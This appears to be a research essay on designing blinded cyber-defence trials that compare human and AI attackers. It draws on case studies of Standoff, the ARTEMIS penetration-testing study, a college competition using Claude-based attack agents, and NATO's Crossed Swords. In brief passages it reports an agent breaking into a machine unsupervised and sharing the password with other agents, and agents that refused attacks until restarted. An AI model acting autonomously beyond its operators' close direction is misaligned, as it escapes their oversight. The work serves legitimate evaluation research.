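Almost none of this shift comes from the difference between the groups' guesses. If 65% of the defenders in both groups believed they faced an AI, the lead would still be −3 points. Petroff and colleagues count blinding as successful when both groups have the same beliefs, which is reasonable if a belief affects both groups' results equally. Equal beliefs aren't enough here, because the same belief helps defenders against one attacker and hurts them against the other. A report should give the overall share of "AI" guesses as well as the difference between the groups.

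To estimate *B_A* and *B_H*, organisers need a separate comparison that randomly varies the briefing. They can't get these values by sorting teams by their guesses. Without such a comparison, organisers can only try a range of plausible values and report which would reverse the result.

### The medical dispute over guess tests

Medical researchers disagree about whether to test blinding. In 2001, the CONSORT guideline recommended reporting whether blinding had succeeded, but later versions dropped the recommendation. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) supports such tests and says researchers usually neglect them. A review of 1,599 blinded trials, cited in *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, found that only 31 had reported a test of blinding.

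David Sackett, a leading critic of the tests, called them a "mug's game". Webster and colleagues recount his main example, a stroke prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. Their guesses reflected the patients' results and their own expectations, not a failure of blinding.

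Senn goes further and argues that a successful trial should lead to "unblinding through efficacy". If a drug works dramatically, patients will notice, and this is no reason to distrust the result. Webster and colleagues accept this but still want researchers to report patients' guesses about their treatment. They distinguish a patient who recognises an antidepressant because she feels better from one who recognises it by a dry mouth and then feels better because she expects to. Asking patients the reason for their guess can help separate these cases, though not always.

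The argument for asking is stronger in a live cyber trial, because defenders who recognise the agent in the first hour can use that knowledge for the rest of the run. Their reasons also show whether the organisers made a mistake. If a defender says the machine was called "agent-01", the organisers should remove that clue before the next run, because it wouldn't exist in a real attack. But a real victim could also see an attacker try forty passwords on six machines at once, so that clue belongs in a realistic test of the agent.

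### When real defenders know they face an AI

Blinding can look artificial if real defenders often know, or at least assume, that an attacker is using AI. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review of the practice in medicine, similarly notes that blinding suits trials that test whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions but may be less relevant to trials that imitate routine care.

A bank that has received a warning about a particular agent should test staff who have had the same warning. Blinding is more useful for comparing a human attacker with an AI attacker, or for estimating what happens to an organisation that has had no warning.

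Defenders in a real incident may suspect that the attacker is an AI, but they seldom have anyone to confirm it. They have to judge from the logs, as they would in a blinded full-speed run. A briefing that announces the attacker's type could therefore make them more certain than they would be at work. If both situations matter, organisers can randomly give some teams a truthful announcement and others the neutral briefing, and report the results separately.

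### Consent and debriefing

Defenders can agree to a blinded trial without knowing which attacker they will face. The consent form should explain that the attacker may be a human, an AI or both, that the organisers will not reveal which until the trial ends, and what they will record. Blizzard gave StarCraft players much of this information, let them opt in or out at any time and warned that games against AlphaStar would count towards their ranking. Most opted in, according to Vinyals and colleagues.

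Telling defenders on the consent form that the attacker may be an AI limits what the trial can measure, because they then know it is possible. A covert test avoids this, but only management has agreed to it. Employees may spend a stressful night on what they think is a real attack, and later worry that their mistakes will affect their careers. Organisers could ask staff to agree to unannounced tests during the year, and promise to keep individual results from their managers. Telling volunteers that an AI attacker is human requires a stronger justification than withholding the attacker's type, because it involves lying to them.

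The organisers also need a rule for revealing the attacker's type early. Medical trials specify emergencies in which a doctor may learn a patient's treatment. The equivalent in a cyber trial would be an agent leaving the range or a defender being about to report a real crime. The person holding the key should be reachable throughout the run, and the report should list every time someone used the key.

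After participants made their last guess, Lensen and colleagues told them which procedure they had received. Organisers should likewise tell defenders which type of attacker they faced, show them how the attack unfolded and let them ask for their data to be withdrawn. In a trial with several runs, organisers have to wait until every team has finished before revealing the type, because a team that learns it could use it in its next run or pass it on to others. Organisers can still hold a technical debrief after each run, but a timeline of the attacker's actions may reveal its type, so every team should get the same amount of detail whichever attacker it faced.

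## Mixing human and AI attackers in one trial

If every attacker is an AI, defenders won't stay uncertain about the attacker's type for long. Including runs by human attackers gives them a real reason to doubt, and also provides a baseline for the AI's results. If an agent reaches its goal in 45% of runs, it may be strong or the defenders may be weak. But if professional hackers succeed in only 20% of runs against the same teams on the same network, the agent is plainly a serious attacker.

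Human runs used as a yardstick for the AI agent need a skilled attacker who works at full effort, under the agent's conditions, for the whole run. If a human run is only there as cover, to keep defenders from assuming that every attacker is an AI, it just has to look plausible, so a less experienced hacker might do. Organisers shouldn't ask people to imitate an agent to improve the cover, because their scores would no longer measure what a human attacker can achieve.

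A few human runs are not enough for a precise comparison or effective blinding. If the scores of AI and human attackers vary by the same amount, the variance of the difference between their mean scores is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of AI and human runs. With 20 runs in total, a split of 16 AI and 4 human runs gives a margin of error 25% wider than an even split. Blinding is also weak with the 16–4 split, since a defender who always guesses "AI" would be right 80% of the time.

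### Alternating, simultaneous and joint attacks

Organisers can combine the attackers in three ways.

| Arrangement | What organisers can learn | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating runs, with one attacker in each | How each attacker does alone against the same teams | Time, because every human run takes up a slot |
| Simultaneous attacks on one network by attackers who work separately | How defenders cope with two intruders at once | Certainty about which attacker caused the damage |
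| Joint teams, in which people direct agents | How much harm people can do with agents | Knowledge of what the agent contributed |

Alternating runs are the easiest to interpret because only one attacker is on the network at a time, so any damage came from that attacker. The order of the runs and carryover between them still matter.

Simultaneous attacks avoid order effects, since both attackers face the same defenders at the same time. But each attacker can change the other's chances. Suppose the agent reaches its target in 50% of runs when it attacks alone, and the human in 40%. When they attack together, the agent's noisy scanning keeps the defenders busy. The defenders catch the agent a little more often and the human much less often, so the agent succeeds in 45% of runs and the human in 60%. The human now seems to lead by 15 points, although the agent leads by 10 when each attacks alone.

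Organisers can give each attacker its own target file and record everything it does. They will know who took which file, but not whether the theft succeeded because the other attacker distracted the defenders or left a way into the system. They also need runs with a single attacker to find that out.

It is hard to divide credit for a joint team's score between the person and the agent. Suppose a person scores 50 alone, an agent scores 60 alone, and the two score 75 together. Adding the agent raises the person's score by 25 points, and adding the person raises the agent's score by 15, but neither figure is the agent's share of the 75. A trial that includes only joint teams can't measure either gain.

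### How the mix sets expectations

The share of AI runs in a trial affects how defenders read the evidence. Suppose a clue, such as an instant change of method after an error, is three times as likely to come from an AI as from a person. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the defender held beforehand by three:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{clue})} = 3 \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

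A defender who expects an AI in half the runs starts at odds of 1 to 1, and the first clue moves her to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the attacker is an AI. If she expects an AI in only a fifth of the runs, she starts at 1 to 4 and moves to 3 to 4, or 43%. The table also shows the effect of a second, independent clue of the same strength.

| Share of AI runs she expects | After one clue | After two clues |
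|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% |

These differences can change what the analyst does. She could isolate a suspicious machine and lose 6 points, or check the alert first and lose, on average, 2 points if the intruder was human and 10 if it was an AI. If the probability of an AI is 75%, she would lose 8 points on average by checking first, so she isolates the machine. At 43%, she would lose 5.4, so she checks first. The same agent, triggering the same alert, therefore gets ten more minutes in the trial with fewer AI runs.

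An even split is therefore good for comparing attackers but may make defenders quicker to suspect an AI than they would be at work. If organisers have enough teams, they can test this by randomly assigning some teams a schedule with half AI runs and others a schedule with one-fifth AI runs, telling each team its true share, and comparing the agent's scores. If organisers don't announce the share, defenders will make their own assumptions, so it is worth asking each defender before the first run how many AI attackers they expect.

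### Schedules that give away the next attacker

Announcing how many runs each attacker will make can reveal to defenders which kind of attacker they face. Suppose a team knows it will face one person and one agent, in random order. An analyst who is 90% sure that the first attacker was a person is also 90% sure, before the second run starts, that the second will be an agent. One clue of the kind above then makes her 96% sure. If the organisers had drawn the second attacker independently, the same clue would have left her only 75% sure.

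Longer blocks have the same weakness. If defenders are told that a block of four runs has two human and two AI attackers, anyone who has identified the first three can deduce the last. A team that identified every attacker by the end of its run, and always guessed the type with more runs left, would correctly predict 71% of attackers on average before their runs began.

Random allocation avoids this. The organisers draw separately for every run and announce only the probability, for example that each attacker has a 50% chance of being an AI. Defenders then can't use earlier runs to work out which type of attacker comes next. The drawback is that a team may meet more of one type than the other. Over four runs at 50%, a team would meet two attackers of each type only 37.5% of the time, and would meet the same type four times in a row 12.5% of the time.

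With enough teams, organisers can balance the order of attackers without making the next attacker predictable. For two runs, they can use the same four orders that measure attacker-specific learning: human then AI, AI then human, human twice, and AI twice. If they randomly assign equal numbers of teams to each order, both attackers appear equally often in each position. A team that has identified its first attacker still has an even chance of facing either type in the second run, provided that teams don't tell each other what they faced. Four runs have 16 possible orders, so the number of teams must be a multiple of 16.

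### Identifying attackers at Standoff

At the eight-hour Standoff exercise in October 2026, defenders had to distinguish attacks by AI agents from attacks by people. *ИИ в атаке и защите* (CNews, 2026), a supplier news item on the results, presents this as the first time Standoff participants investigated anything other than attacks by real hackers. The teams, from government, finance, retail, property, telecoms and IT, also had to trace each attack from the point of entry to the intruder's goal.

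The organiser, Positive Technologies, announced the results on 9 October. According to Antipov, beCloud won a special award, "AI detectives", for identifying the source of the attacks most accurately. His account gives no accuracy figures for any team, nor the number of attacks that came from people and from agents. MaxPatrol O2, the company's automated investigation system, worked on the incidents alongside the teams, but Antipov notes that the organiser published neither its rank nor a comparable score.

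Even the percentage of correct guesses would have been hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks were human and how many were AI. Suppose AI agents carried out 16 of 20 attacks. A team that blamed an AI every time would be right in 80% of cases. A team that recognised all four human attacks and 12 of the 16 AI attacks would get the same score, although only the second team can tell the two apart.

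The winner may also have had relevant practice. CNews' *beCloud внедрил Standoff Defend для постоянной практики команды своего центра кибербезопасности* (2026) reports that beCloud, a Belarusian cloud provider, adopted the organiser's online range in August to give its security staff regular practice. A week earlier, *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (Antipov, 2026) had described a Positive Technologies range where defenders would train against groups of AI agents that choose their own route. If beCloud's staff trained against those agents, they may have recognised them in particular rather than AI attackers in general.

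beCloud did not finish in the overall top three, which were NullSec, APT DOM and Citrusaurus. Recognising an AI and limiting the harm to a business may thus be fairly separate skills, though one team's result is thin evidence for that. The organisers weighted the harm by type of incident. For a leak of personal data, complete evidence counted for more, while for disrupted equipment they put more weight on speed.

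### ARTEMIS and the IT staff who let attacks through

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used people only as a baseline for AI agents. Ten professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in normal use. The researchers built one of the agent harnesses, ARTEMIS. In it, a supervising model hands tasks to any number of sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

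All the attackers used the same virtual machine and operating system. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least 10 hours. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only the first 10. The total score increases with the difficulty and severity of valid findings.

| Attacker | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
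| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It ranked second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its high place doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the two. The gap between ARTEMIS and Codex, both running GPT-5, suggests the harness made a large difference. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper statistical tests. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how current agents compare with professionals.

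The study can't show how defenders would have fared. The university's IT staff knew about the test, and one of them watched the network's logs for problems while the agents worked. Staff manually approved flagged actions that the security systems would normally have blocked, so an attacker could carry on after setting off an alarm. Counting each attacker's flagged actions would at least give a rough comparison of how visible people and agents were.

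Staff also helped the researchers confirm and fix the weaknesses. Any repairs made between attackers' sessions would have made the network harder for later attackers to break into, much as a defender's repairs do in a live trial. Eight of the ten professionals found the same serious flaw in a remote-control device, so at least that flaw seems to have stayed open for most of the study.

### Attackers with agents in the college competition

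Defenders fought back in the 2026 college competition, but the attackers mixed people and agents in ways that make it hard to separate human results from agent results. At the western regional final in March, about 30 attackers worked on a stage in full view of the teams. A defender could sometimes see who had just broken into her network, but not whether an agent had carried out the break-in.

That event came close to a useful experiment because four of the eight student attackers used Swarnam, a group of Claude-based agents that qweary had built, and four did not. qweary describes the difference in output as immense but gives no figures for the two groups and doesn't mention random assignment. The only numbers are for qweary's own results, which were 5 to 10 findings at earlier events and more than 30 on the first day with Swarnam. More experience and a different network could account for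 some of that increase.

Other conditions varied too. Connection problems slowed some agents on the first day, and one set of agents refused to carry out any attacks until qweary restarted it. The student defenders had credits to use Claude themselves. The lead attacker sometimes asked for heavier or lighter attacks on particular teams, so a team's losses depended partly on those choices.

The national final in April used a different arrangement. *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (UT San Antonio) describes a virtual event in which students administered a simulated commercial network. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) explains that the organisers assigned each defender team a crew of two to four attackers, who rarely touched another crew's target. This makes it clearer which crew caused the damage. But each team faced a different crew, so a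 low score could mean a weak team or a strong crew.

The type of attacker also varied with the type of defender. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes two veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, who relied so heavily on Claude Code that they sometimes went out for food while it kept attacking. They faced the only team made up entirely of AI agents, which came seventh of 11. No student team faced this pair, so we can't tell from the result how human defenders would have done against them, or whether the AI team would have done better against attackers who used less AI.

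Even a detailed log may not show whether a human or an AI agent deserves credit for a crew's attack. While correcting a mistake by the agents, Qweary found a powerful account that a defender had left exposed, and the whole crew used it for the rest of the event. A colleague who never used an agent might have carried out a later attack, but that attack still depended on a discovery that began with the agents' mistake.

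The attackers also changed during the event. Between the two days, Qweary used the first day's records to improve the agents' instructions. Meanwhile, the defenders built firewalls that frustrated several experienced attackers on the second day. Comparing the two days would therefore mix the effects of both sides' learning.

### Crossed Swords 2026

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia organises Crossed Swords, an exercise that trains people for offensive cyber operations. Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*, lists more than 250 participants from over 40 countries for the 2026 event, with an active phase in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the organisers added AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak to the training.

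Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. Alea's *Alias Roboticsen AA erabili dute NATOren azken ziberdefentsa ariketetan* reports that Crossed Swords also included a trial of a platform from Alias Robotics, a company in the Basque Country.

Training of this kind can show what military operators manage to do with agents and where they get stuck, but measuring how agents change the task for defenders would also require comparable crews to attack the same defended network without agents. With so many operators in one place, the organisers could randomly assign agents to some crews and record how long defenders take to notice each crew. Crews would need to finish their training first, or the results would mainly reflect how quickly people learn a new tool.

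### Matching time, tools and goals

Differences in conditions can easily be mistaken for differences between people and AI. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) gives several examples. In a hacking contest in March 2025, Claude came 30th of 161 teams after the researcher responsible for it started it 32 minutes late. It would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Claude also had an advantage, because several copies of it worked on different puzzles at once.

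An AI attacker can do more work than a human in the same number of hours because it can run several sub-agents at once. ARTEMIS averaged nearly three and peaked at eight, so its 10 hours contained far more than 10 hours of one attacker's work. Organisers could match on cost instead. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional, 10 hours cost $600, which would pay for about 33 hours of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. A company that wants to know how quickly an intruder could reach its data should match on elapsed hours and let the agent work in parallel. If it wants to know which attacker a criminal with a fixed budget would choose, it should match on cost.

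Identical tools can also favour one side. ARTEMIS struggled with programs that require a mouse and a screen, and missed the serious flaw that eight professionals found in the remote-control device. But it used the command line to break into an old server whose web page the professionals' browsers refused to load. Removing both machines from the comparison would hide real differences between the attackers, so organisers should report separately on targets that only one of the attackers could use.

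Goals are the hardest thing to match, because people bring their own. Skilled professionals in the ARTEMIS study often used one weakness to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. Scoring by the number of findings favours ARTEMIS's approach, while scoring by stolen files favours the professionals'. At the college final, one crew enlarged the defenders' mouse cursor as a joke, which an agent told to maximise damage would be unlikely to spend time on. For a comparison, human and AI attackers need the same written goal, scoring and stopping rule. The people also need a reason to keep trying after they have done enough to earn their fee.

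### When human attackers use agents too

Many of the strongest human attackers now use AI agents. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Lower-ranked teams were less likely to use them.

This pattern makes it risky to compare attackers who chose to use an agent with those who didn't. Suppose strong attackers score 70 and weak ones score 40, with or without an agent. If 80% of the agent users are strong but only 20% of the others are, the users will average 64 and the others 46. The agents will appear to add 18 points even though they add nothing. Organisers can avoid this by giving everyone time to learn to use the agent, then choosing at random who gets it.

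Trial designers also have to decide whether the human attackers used for comparison can use AI. Professionals without AI show what an attacker could do before agents existed, which helps show how much an agent adds. Professionals with their usual tools are closer to the human attackers that organisations now face, and banning agents might handicap people who have come to rely on them. If a trial can include both groups, the difference between them is worth reporting.

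The labels need definitions that someone can check. A run might count as human if no language model took part, and as AI if nobody gave the agent instructions after the start. Any other run would be joint, which is a very broad category. Cowen and Anderson watched their agents closely and gave them narrow tasks, yet during one lunch an agent noticed new software on a defended machine, broke in with its default password and shared the password with the other agents. During that time, the defenders faced an autonomous attacker in a run that most people would call joint.

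Recording who chose each target and who approved each attack would let analysts describe a joint run hour by hour and help them score the defenders' guesses. If a person planned the attack and an agent carried it out, a defender who answers "AI" is partly right. Organisers could instead ask defenders separately who was carrying out the attack at a given time and who was deciding where it went next.
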